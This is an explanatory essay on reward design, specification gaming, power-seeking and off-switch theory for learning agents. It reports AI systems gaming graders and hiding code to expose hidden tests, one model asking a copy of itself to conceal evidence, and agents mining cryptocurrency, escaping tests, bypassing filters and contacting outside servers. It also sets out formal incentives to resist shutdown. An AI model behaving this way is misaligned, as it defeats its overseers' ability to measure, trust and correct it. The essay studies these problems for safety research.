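With HaSD, the agent reached nearly as many goals as with unguided practice and incurred a bit more than half the penalty, but it still went into hazards. The method also needs plenty of feedback. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were about as badly aligned as LSD's. In most of the experiments, the comparisons came from a formula that already contained the goal. The researchers tried human judgement once, making 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour and training a model on them to stand in for a person. The results were similar but noisier.

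Language can also define what counts as variety among skills. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find skills that differ in meaning, based on a user's prompt. On a simulated robot arm, this gave more diverse skills than five earlier methods. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) starts from expert recordings. A language model proposes where to cut them, and an algorithm merges the pieces into reusable skills. These skills sped up learning on long tasks in a grid world and a simulated household.

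| Method | What people supply | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| FoG | A phrase or instruction, and a model trained on human data | A single state reveals whether the behaviour is acceptable |
| Rho and colleagues | A prompt, and a language model | According to Yang and colleagues, exact information about the state is available |
| HaSD | Many comparisons between clips | People can judge a clip by watching it, and the learned reward still fits new behaviour |
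| DoDont | Recorded demonstrations | The classifier picks up the behaviour and not the background |
| Fu and colleagues | Expert recordings | An expert can already do similar tasks |

All five methods bring back some of the human input that unsupervised RL had removed. That's a reasonable trade for keeping a robot from rolling over. But these methods mostly shape how an agent moves and where it goes, which is much easier than getting a general agent to pursue whatever a user asks for.

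### A reward that adapts to the user

Silver and Sutton want users to set the agent's goal while using it. In their sketch, the reward function is a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a reward. The network selects signals from the world that suit the user's request, so "help me learn Spanish" might lead to a reward based on exam results.

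A simplified version of the "improve my fitness" example, with made-up numbers, gives one point per thousand steps plus w points per hour of sleep.

| Plan the agent could recommend | Steps | Sleep | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | 14,000 | 5 hours | 19 | 24 |
| Shorter walks at lunchtime | 9,000 | 8 hours | 17 | 25 |

With w = 1, the agent recommends the late walks. After a week the user is exhausted and reports being dissatisfied. The system raises w to 2, and the agent switches to lunchtime walks. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because the upper level adjusts the reward to increase the user's satisfaction and the lower level trains the agent on the measured signals. The user only needs to give feedback occasionally, while the sensors produce data all day, so a little human data can guide a lot of learning.

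They claim that misaligned reward functions can "often" be corrected step by step in this way. For example, they imagine a system that makes paperclips until it has used up the planet, and argue that its reward could change long before that if it noticed people were worried. They compare this to how people adjust the goals they set each other when somebody games a goal or neglects something important. They admit that, as with goals between people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he didn't want to claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

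The comparison with people is helpful but incomplete. A manager who changes a sales target can usually find out what the sales staff did, and the staff can't prevent the change. Byrnes's reply is about agents for which neither is true.

### Forced and faked signals

Byrnes, who works on how to give RL agents good motivations, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI will come from RL and disagrees only about whether their plan could direct it. A reward for steps actually rewards whatever the wearable tracker registers, so the agent could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. In the example above, 100,000 shaken steps and eight hours of sleep would earn 116 points. Changing the weights doesn't help, because as long as steps count for anything, the shaker earns more points than the lunchtime walks. The agent could also drug the user to fake good sleep,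 or force the user to exercise under threat of death, which would produce genuine steps.

Byrnes imagines a system that chooses weights for a hundred signals. He argues that if every choice leads to dangerous behaviour, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help, and he calls the range of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit". He challenges Silver to write down any reward function for human well-being, and promises to explain how an agent could game it.

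One commenter objected that human feedback would fix examples like these. A user whose tracker had vanished would complain, and developers would change the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works for today's agents. Developers already train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the environment and try again. He expects this to keep working for quite a while.

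Another commenter argued that specification gaming would limit an agent's abilities as well as its obedience. AlphaZero became superhuman in games whose rules left nothing to exploit, but an agent rewarded for scientific papers that merely look good won't become a great scientist. The commenter thought developers would therefore have to solve specification gaming before they could build anything very dangerous. Byrnes replied that developers could simply check that a paper's result holds up before giving the reward. The agent would then have to learn from rare and delayed rewards, which he thinks any generally capable agent must be able to do.

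The premise is strong when the agent can reach the sensor without anyone noticing, and weaker when the agent can only send messages to a phone, because then it can't move a tracker. Faking a number also takes much less power than coercing a person, so the two halves of Byrnes's premise shouldn't be given equal weight.

### Manipulated feedback

The reward can also depend on the user's reported satisfaction, but then the agent can raise the reward by deceiving or pressuring the user. Silver suggested in the podcast that an agent could respond to people's signs of distress and happiness. Byrnes replies that the agent could score even higher by forcing people to look happy or by altering them so that they do.

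A commenter thought AI researchers would find this unconvincing, because an agent is weak when it first learns what to value, so it can't coerce anyone, and any clumsy attempt would earn it a bad rating. Byrnes compared this argument to claiming that a chess program that has learned not to lose its queen will never discover a queen sacrifice. People also invented ice cream and video games long after the human reward system had taken shape, and enjoy them because they trigger it so well.

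The chess comparison works only in part. A chess program can lose millions of games without consequence while it learns which sacrifices work, whereas an agent caught trying to manipulate its user may not get another attempt. But an agent with a good model of its user wouldn't need to practise on the real person. The commenter thought a different failure was more likely, in which the agent learns an odd proxy for approval that fails in new situations. Either way, the user doesn't get the goal they intended.

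The discussion also includes a defence of feedback by Byrnes. He imagines a user who presses a reward button only when certain of not regretting it later. If asked to earn a billion dollars, the agent would do all the work itself, and the user would press the button after a waiting period and a careful look at the accounts. The user can judge the result without knowing how to achieve it, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps the rain off without knowing how to make one. This is close to Silver and Sutton's idea of judging actions by their consequences, and Byrnes thinks it could direct a very capable agent profitably for a time.

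He thinks it would fail in two cases. The agent might become able to seize the button, or people might be unable to judge the work even afterwards, as with research on how to control AI. Experts have disagreed about that research for years, so some of them must have accepted bad arguments. A commenter replied that in many fields checking a solution is far easier than finding one. That is true of proofs written in Lean, but much less clear for a claim that a future agent will behave well.

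They also disagreed about what an agent with a reward button would want. The commenter expected a clever agent to bypass the button and use the wire behind the wall to give itself reward directly. Byrnes thinks an agent tends to want whatever reliably came before its reward, in this case the button being pressed. By analogy, he knows roughly what addictive drugs do but doesn't want to take them. He thinks the agent would guard the button and perhaps take it over, which would be little better for the user.

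### Correction that comes too late

Silver and Sutton's argument requires corrections to arrive before the damage is done. Byrnes thinks an agent that plans well enough will treat correction as an obstacle to plan around, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. If it wants something its programmers don't, it has a reason to look well-behaved while it gathers resources and makes itself hard to switch off. Until it does so, the cycle of training and fixing will keep producing better demonstrations and higher profits, so he expects the change from useful to dangerous to be fairly sharp. The fixes may also hide warning signs, because training an agent not to lie badly may teach it to lie well instead of making it stop lying.

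Another commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver would reply that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem and that developers will have time to work on it before any agent can do catastrophic harm. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution, so nobody should count on finding one in time. He guesses that a solution exists, because some very intelligent people have good values.

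A different commenter asked when the fixes would stop working. If they fail before AI can automate AI research, developers will have to invest in better ones. If they fail well after that, AI systems may already have helped solve the problem. The dangerous case is a failure between those two points. Another commenter pointed out that this assumes companies learn from their failures, and said experience suggests they don't.

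A further premise of these arguments is that the agent doesn't care about people at all. Byrnes argues that most people have innate social drives, and that language models are generally nice because they imitate such people. An agent trained only from experience has no such drives and doesn't imitate people, so it would be kind only if its reward function made it so, and nobody knows how to write one that does. Byrnes therefore says that people could be "all-but-certain" that a powerful agent of this kind was only pretending to be nice. A commenter suggested that RL might instead produce habits and aversions without any explicit plan to maximise reward. Byrnes didn't think the difference mattered, because an agent can also be callous out of habit.

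The argument depends mostly on this premise, which nobody has tested because nobody has built such an agent. The argument is a good reason not to assume that the agent will be kind, but it doesn't justify near-certainty about what the agent will want. It applies much more to Ineffable's plan than to a language model with some RL added.

Byrnes considers giving the agent only short-term goals, such as better fitness over the next hour. That would remove much of its incentive to take control of anything. It would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want, and Byrnes agrees with them that general intelligence probably needs it.

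### Cheating in current models

Language models are the only agents capable enough to provide evidence on these questions. Their training began with human text, so they don't test the claim about agents trained without it. But they also receive a lot of RL with automatic graders, and they do game those graders.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions,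 and this code revealed the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
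| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Transformer points out that, under the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and behind Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes gives a number far beyond what the tasks can measure, and counting them as failures may hide what the model could have done without cheating. So specification gaming makes an agent difficult to assess as well as to direct.

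METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of Sol. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that the model has cheated on tasks.

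The result counts against a prediction Byrnes made in the 2025 discussion. He called the dishonesty of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, a minor problem in the training setup and expected the big companies to correct it very soon without any new ideas. More than a year later, a newer OpenAI model set METR's record for detected cheating. The problem may still be fixable, but fixing it has been harder than he expected.

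METR has a mixed view of Byrnes's worry about hidden misbehaviour. OpenAI shared incidents with METR, including Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was still reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, since this suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse ones. It would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer of these tendencies, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI also doesn't train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

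An agent that learns to exploit a flaw in one reward may also misbehave on tasks where the reward is fine. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in its production training environments was followed by wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalises strongly. If these findings hold generally, specification gaming would itself cause a kind of misgeneralisation.

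It is uncertain how long such changes last. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examined a related effect, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. A few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. The experiments didn't involve reward hacking, so they don't contradict Anthropic's result, but they are a reason to be careful about calling such changes either permanent or easy to reverse.

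Researchers are also trying to prevent models from learning to cheat. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared training runs on mathematics problems in which a model learned shortcuts with runs in which it didn't. The main directions in which training changed the network's weights shifted much more in the runs with shortcuts. When they restricted the updates to directions taken from a clean run, the model learned shortcuts later and kept more of its performance on the actual task. They don't claim that the method eliminates shortcuts, and it requires a run already known to be clean.

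## Limiting what such an agent does

Whatever goal an agent has, people also need to limit its actions and effects. The difficulty of setting those limits depends partly on which behavior the agent's own reward reinforces.

### A vase and an off switch

This example uses the same four rooms, without the screen. Room 3 now contains a vase, and an agent in that room has one extra action, which permanently breaks the vase. The operator has a switch that turns the agent off permanently. While the agent is running, the world can be in eight states, because the agent can be in any of the four rooms with the vase intact or broken.

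Suppose the agent is rewarded for learning eight distinguishable skills. If it never breaks the vase, an observer can tell only four final states apart, so the reward, which is the mutual information between skill and final state, is at most 2 bits. If the agent breaks the vase in four of the skills before walking to a room, all eight final states differ and the reward rises to 3 bits. Coverage rewards also favor breaking the vase, because the entropy of the visited states can't exceed 2 bits unless the agent breaks it.

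Empowerment works the other way. The table gives it for a horizon of five steps, which is just long enough for an agent in room 1 to walk to the vase, break it and walk back.

| State of the world | States the agent can reach in five steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Running, vase intact | 8 | 3 bits |
| Running, vase broken | 4 | 2 bits |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent whose reward at every step is its empowerment never breaks the vase, because doing so would reduce its reward by one bit at every later step. But the agent values the vase only for the option of breaking it. If the owner wanted to throw the vase away, the agent would gain by preventing this. If the agent could glue the pieces together, and looked far enough ahead, it would have no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

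The same formula gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. With γ = 0.9 and the vase intact, an agent that runs forever has a return of 30. If the operator presses the switch after any given step with a probability of one in ten, the expected return falls to 15.8. Avoiding the operator is therefore worth about 14 bits to the agent, although the formula has no term for survival. An agent that trains on distinguishable skills has less to lose from shutdown. If some behaviour reliably made the operator press the switch, one skill could specialise in it, since the off state is easy to recognise. With nine codes and nine final states, the reward would rise to 3.17 bits.

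Surprise rewards cause a different problem. If someone leaves the front door ajar, the vacuum's reward is highest outside the owner's intended limits, because everything there is unfamiliar. The curiosity agents described earlier couldn't leave their intended area, because they trained in games and simulators with nothing outside. The formulas show that such agents have a reason to leave, but nobody has measured how often they would do so in a real home.

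### Why many goals favour keeping options open

An empowerment agent keeps its options open because it is rewarded directly for having them. According to a broader argument, agents with ordinary goals will also keep their options open, because options help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence* in 2012. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

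Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of (V*(s) − R(s))

V*(s) is the best possible return from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a sum over time into a reward per step. Turner and colleagues prefer this measure to empowerment because it doesn't need an arbitrary horizon. In some worlds, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even.

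Suppose every state in the four rooms has a random reward between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. The best plan is to walk to the state with the highest reward and stay there. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). Suppose also that the agent can choose whether to let the operator switch it off, so "off" is one of the states where it can end up.

| State of the world | Places where the agent can end up | Power |
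|---|---|---|
| Running, vase intact | 9 | 0.90 |
| Running, vase broken | 5 | 0.83 |
| Switched off | 1 | 0.50 |

If being off is the best outcome under some goal, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for any of the eight running states gives a goal under which the agent should stay on. There are eight such swaps, so a random goal favours shutdown only one time in nine. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it, and usually more do.

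The argument protects the vase much less. Turner and colleagues remark that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because that strictly reduces the available options. In the four rooms, however, the best place to end up has a broken vase for four in nine random goals. An agent with one of those goals breaks the vase, so the tendency to leave it intact can be a majority of only five to four.

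The theorems also depend on several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent sees all of them.
- The agent's policy is optimal.
- The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, state for state. Irregular randomness in the world can break this match.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent must care about the distant future as much as the present. The results for other discounts need symmetries that Turner and colleagues themselves call hard to satisfy.

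Even when the theorems apply, gaining power isn't always the best move. In one of their examples, one path leads to a state with power 0.75 and another to a state with power 0.67. The second path is still best for two-thirds of random goals, because going through the more powerful state would be a detour.

### How much the theorems predict

Real agents are rarely optimal, and their designers don't draw goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points and say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

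*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that aren't optimal. In its Pac-Man example, the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, dying is best in only two of the six possible orders. The same kind of counting works for an agent that isn't optimal if it is *retargetable*, which means that changing a setting, such as the reward, can switch its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. For example, a rule could take a number from 1 to 6 and walk into the ghost only if the number is 1. This rule doesn't optimise anything, but five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. A rule that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

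Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to become more retargetable as they become more useful. This applies especially well to the agents discussed here, because a model that accepts a code for any reward is built to be retargetable. But a rule that picks an outcome at random also passes their test, since two of the three outcomes involve staying alive. Their theorem is therefore about which outcomes are more common across settings, and it doesn't show that an agent would actively resist being switched off.

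The objection about random goals also has partial answers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that extends the results to agents that learn their own goals during training. Some unsupervised methods, such as forward-backward models, do draw goals at random, training on random codes that stand in for rewards. After training, though, a user makes a non-random choice of goal.

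The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals and disputes what follows from that. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for the third claim would have to show that agents care so little about anything else that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power. Thorstad doesn't think the usual examples of badly specified rewards come close to showing this. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that its only aim was to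 cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

His distinction is sound, and the theorems alone support only the first claim and part of the second. However, his evidence about morality comes from a model trained on a huge amount of human writing. The strict proposal excludes that writing, so his test doesn't answer Byrnes's worry about agents that never learned from people. A model's answers in conversation are also weaker evidence than its actions when it has tools.

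*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that power is a convergent goal but argues that this is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A household robot has no such chance, so the theorems don't help much in predicting what it will do. Training an agent not to seek power is also hard. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, penalising power-seeking whenever people observe it could teach an agent to seek power discreetly.

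### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

An agent might have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it isn't sure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a single decision by a robot that wants whatever is best for its owner. The robot has a plan whose value to the owner is U, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once (worth U), switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the owner to either allow it or switch the robot off.

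Suppose the vacuum finds small beads on the carpet. There is a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case sucking them up earns 10 points, and a 40% chance that they come from a torn necklace, in which case it loses 10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. If the robot waits, the owner lets it continue if the beads are rubbish and switches it off if they are from the necklace, so waiting is worth 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting if the owner is perfectly rational, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

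This works only because the robot learns something from the owner's decision. If the switch went off at random, as in a power cut, the robot would learn nothing from it and would never do better by waiting. Owners also make mistakes, and the table shows what happens if they choose wrongly equally often for rubbish and for jewellery.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, with a perfect owner | Owner's error rate above which waiting stops paying |
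|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example the robot defers only as long as the owner is wrong less often than the robot would be. That's a reasonable rule for a car carrying a toddler, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, since a small child shouldn't have a button that stops the car. It is less reassuring for an agent that keeps learning from experience. As the agent gets better at predicting what its owner wants, it has less reason to leave the switch alone, and an overconfident agent loses that reason too early.

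For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive its gain from waiting:

gain = σ² × (how strongly the owner's permission depends on U) − |μ| × (chance that the owner overrules the robot)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the owner's good judgement. The second is what the robot would lose if the owner pressed the switch at random. A designer could make the first term larger by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but the robot would then be less useful because it would fail to recognise good plans. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available to the robot, which is a problem for agents with very general abilities.

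*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that estimates its owner's preferences with a learned model. If the owner is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the owner has limited rationality, the robot must be uncertain about those preferences to leave the switch alone, and even that is not always enough. The paper warns against building such robots on learned models that give a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty.

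The game covers only one decision, whereas a real agent makes many. It also assumes that the owner's press is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the robot in the game aims to do what the owner wants, but an agent that trains on curiosity or empowerment computes its reward from a known formula. That agent has no uncertainty about its reward for the operator's press to resolve, so it has no reason to wait. The adaptive reward that Silver and Sutton propose would help only if the agent treated its current reward as an estimate of what the user wants, instead of as the thing to maximise.

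### Learning without causing damage

If an agent's own reward gives it no reason to be careful, designers can use *constrained training*, which adds a second signal, called a cost, and trains the agent to get the highest return that keeps the cost below a limit. In the four rooms, the cost could be 1 for breaking the vase and 0 otherwise. A common method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiple whenever the agent exceeds the limit too often. This penalty has to be larger than whatever the agent gains by doing damage. For the eight skills, a penalty of less than 2 bits for each skill that breaks the vase would still give the agent a higher reward, on average, for breaking it.

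An agent that learns a constraint by trial and error has to violate it first. *Safe exploration* aims to prevent such violations during learning, which requires some advance knowledge of what can go wrong. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) studied whether unsupervised practice could supply that knowledge. In their main test, a simulated dot must reach a goal by going around a block without touching it. Before attempting the task, the agent learns from recorded runs, called demonstrations, some of which reach the goal and some of which hit the block. From these it learns a *safe set*, the region from which it expects to reach the goal safely, and uses it to plan its moves.

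With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the agent never reached the goal in the simplest task. A few failures made the safe set shrink until the agent classified every move as dangerous and stayed where it started. Quessy and colleagues fixed this by deleting the latest 25 runs from its memory whenever they had gone badly. The agent could then learn from as few as 25 demonstrations. Deleting records of failure is acceptable when the agent is a dot, but it would need more care where something could break.

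They then replaced the hand-written demonstrations with unsupervised practice. An agent learned four skills over 4 million steps, using a method related to DIAYN that also steers the agent towards chosen states. A program picked the skills that reached the goal and collected collisions by starting skills from random places. This produced 200 demonstrations, half reaching the goal and half hitting the block. An agent trained on these took longer to master the task than one trained on the hand-written demonstrations. But after 50 runs its safe set was larger, and Quessy and colleagues argue that the more varied data also gave it a fuller picture of what could go wrong. They also tried 16 and 64 skills, but these took too long to become useful.

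People still defined the block as forbidden and chose the goal. During practice, they also had to add a penalty for touching the block and a bonus for reaching the goal, because otherwise the agent got stuck on the block. The collisions in the data actually happened in the simulator. Doing the same with vases would mean breaking a hundred of them, or having a simulator that already models how vases break.

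Without a definition of harm, safety can come to mean something else. Zhang (2019), in *Generalized Skill Learning, Safety, and Exploration with Flow-Based Models*, trained agents to reach goals that they set for themselves in rarely visited states. To make them safer, he had them choose the action with the best worst case:

action = the one that maximises the minimum, over possible next states, of (reward + value of the next state)

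On a toy ramp with random disturbances, this agent learned sooner to stay close to the wall, where a disturbance couldn't push it off the side. It protects its own progress towards its goal. If its goal were in room 4 and the vase stood in the way, the same rule would favour the surest route to room 4, whatever happened to the vase. Zhang also wanted an agent that could practise without anyone resetting the simulator. A four-legged body might have been unable to get up after flipping over, so he gave its joints a wider range of movement, which in effect made flipping over harmless.

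*Side-effect penalties* try to avoid listing every possible harm. In 2020 Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed penalising an agent for changing its ability to earn a set of other rewards, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A simplified version uses the bits of empowerment from the four rooms:

reward for the task − λ × |empowerment after the action − empowerment if the agent had done nothing|

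| Action | Bits if the agent does nothing | Bits after the action | Penalty for any change | Penalty for losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | 3 | 2 | 1 × λ | 1 × λ |
| Stops the operator from switching it off | 0 | 3 | 3 × λ | 0 |
| Opens a door to a fifth room | 3 | 3.32 | 0.32 × λ | 0 |

Because of the vertical bars, the formula penalizes gains as well as losses. This discourages the agent from gaining options, including the option of staying on after the operator has decided to shut it down. A penalty for losses alone would protect the vase but leave the agent free to resist shutdown.

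This definition of harm still depends on people to make the important choices. If the agent's description of the world leaves out the vase, the agent isn't penalized for breaking it. If the description includes dust, cleaning counts as a side effect too, because the vacuum can't put the dust back where it was. Someone has to decide that removing the dust is fine and breaking the vase isn't. An operator can also limit the agent's access without defining harm in detail, for example by closing a door to keep the vacuum out of a room, but then the operator has to know every way out.

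### Agents that got past their limits

Recent incidents show what happens when such barriers fail, but they are only indirect evidence about agents that practise without human text or tasks set by people. All of the agents involved began as language models trained on human text, and people had given them tasks.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team at Alibaba, describes an incident during the RL training of the team's programming agent, ROME. Without being instructed to, the agent used some of the computing power meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. The company's firewall raised the alarm, and the team at first suspected an ordinary security breach. The usual measures of training progress had not revealed the problem. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this kind of resource acquisition, but one incident can't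 show whether the agent was seeking resources or had happened on a behaviour it knew from its training text.

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, involved far more agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when a group of agents left the test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, specification gaming led to a failure of bounding, because the agents pursued the score outside the limits of the test. Limits on individual agents also weren't enough once the agents could work together.

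An operator has to notice that an agent is misbehaving before switching it off. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, citing OpenAI. OpenAI stopped the run. The incident did little harm by itself, but it shows that limits can fail in training, while the agent's behaviour is still changing, as well as in tests that invite it to hack. It came two months after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI already had good reason to watch its agents closely.

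Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model, which counts in favour of testing. But testers can only check for this problem when the agent's scope is defined, for example by an assigned task. An agent that practises in an open environment without a task has no scope until somebody defines one.

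In a smaller case from October, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a freely available Alibaba model, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), the model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing. Its written reasoning had indicated that it wouldn't do this, so a model's stated intentions are a poor substitute for a technical barrier. The attempt failed because the test machine had no internet connection, but Cohere said the request could have reached the server from a developer's laptop.

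Cohere sells competing models, and outside researchers doubted that there was any plot. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports their simpler explanation, that the model would have learned to save files on Alibaba's servers by default if Alibaba had trained it in thousands of practice environments that routinely stored files there. Critics also objected that Cohere had investigated by giving the model the start of a network command to complete, which steers it towards such behaviour. Cohere couldn't tell whether the attempt was deliberate or left over from training. It put the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 actions, which could still mean up to 100 attempts a week for a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week.

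## Judging the safety of an agent that keeps learning

Cohere's estimate of fewer than one incident in 100,000 actions applies to one version of one model, in the tests that Cohere ran. Every safety judgement is similarly a claim that a particular system, in a particular setting, will cause no more than an acceptable amount of harm, based on evidence from a particular time. That evidence can remain useful for years if the system stays the same, but if the system keeps learning, the evidence soon applies only to an earlier version of it.

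Suppose an inspector watches the robot vacuum for a week and certifies that it can't get out of the flat. In the third week, the vacuum learns to open the front door by pushing a chair against the lever handle. The inspector was right about the robot as it was in the first week, but the owner needs to know how long the certificate stays valid and whether anything short of a new inspection could extend it.

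### How a judgement expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents, because no single test can certify them. They start from the novelty and learnability conditions for open-endedness and add a measure of harm. If h(A) is the harm that an item A does, and Mₜ is what the observer has learned by time t, then

estimated risk at time t: Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

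An item is acceptable if its estimated risk is at most some threshold ε. Certification over time fails if there are times t < t′ < t* with

Rₜ(A at time t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A at time t*) > ε

Suppose the items are the vacuum's successive policies and the threshold is €5 of expected damage a week. Certification fails if the inspector estimates the expected weekly damage at €2 for policy 20 and €30 for policy 40.

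The inspector makes both estimates in this formula at the same time, so they already expect policy 40 to be dangerous and could end the certificate before the agent reaches it. It would be worse if the inspector also estimated €2 for policy 40 and discovered the true figure only when the damage occurred. The formula leaves out this case, although the rest of the argument is about it.

That argument concerns prediction, because in an open-ended system some later item is always harder to predict than the present ones. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that produces scientific discoveries, most harmless but one a route to a dangerous biological agent. Nobody can tell at the start which discoveries the system will make. They contrast this with ordinary RL, where a fixed reward at least gives people reason to expect high-reward behaviour.

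The difference in predictability between fixed-reward agents and unsupervised agents is smaller than it looks. The fixed reward did not help anyone foresee that a boat-racing agent would spin in circles to collect points. Unsupervised agents often train on a fixed formula too, and people can use it to predict some behaviour, such as an empowerment agent's resistance to being switched off.

There is also a small gap in the mathematics, because Sheth and colleagues infer from a higher average loss that the observer gives later items a lower average probability, which doesn't always follow. With four equally likely outcomes, the average loss is 2 bits, and the average probability of the outcome that occurs is 0.25. If one outcome has a probability of 1/2 and sixteen others have 1/32 each, the loss rises to 3 bits, but the average probability also rises, to 0.27. The main point still holds, because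 the loss is the better measure of surprise.

### An earlier and more doubtful version

The worry is older than language-model agents. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, described a tension between creativity and control and traced it to three levels at which a system can depart from what its designer wants:

- The *ideal objective* is what the designer hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt.
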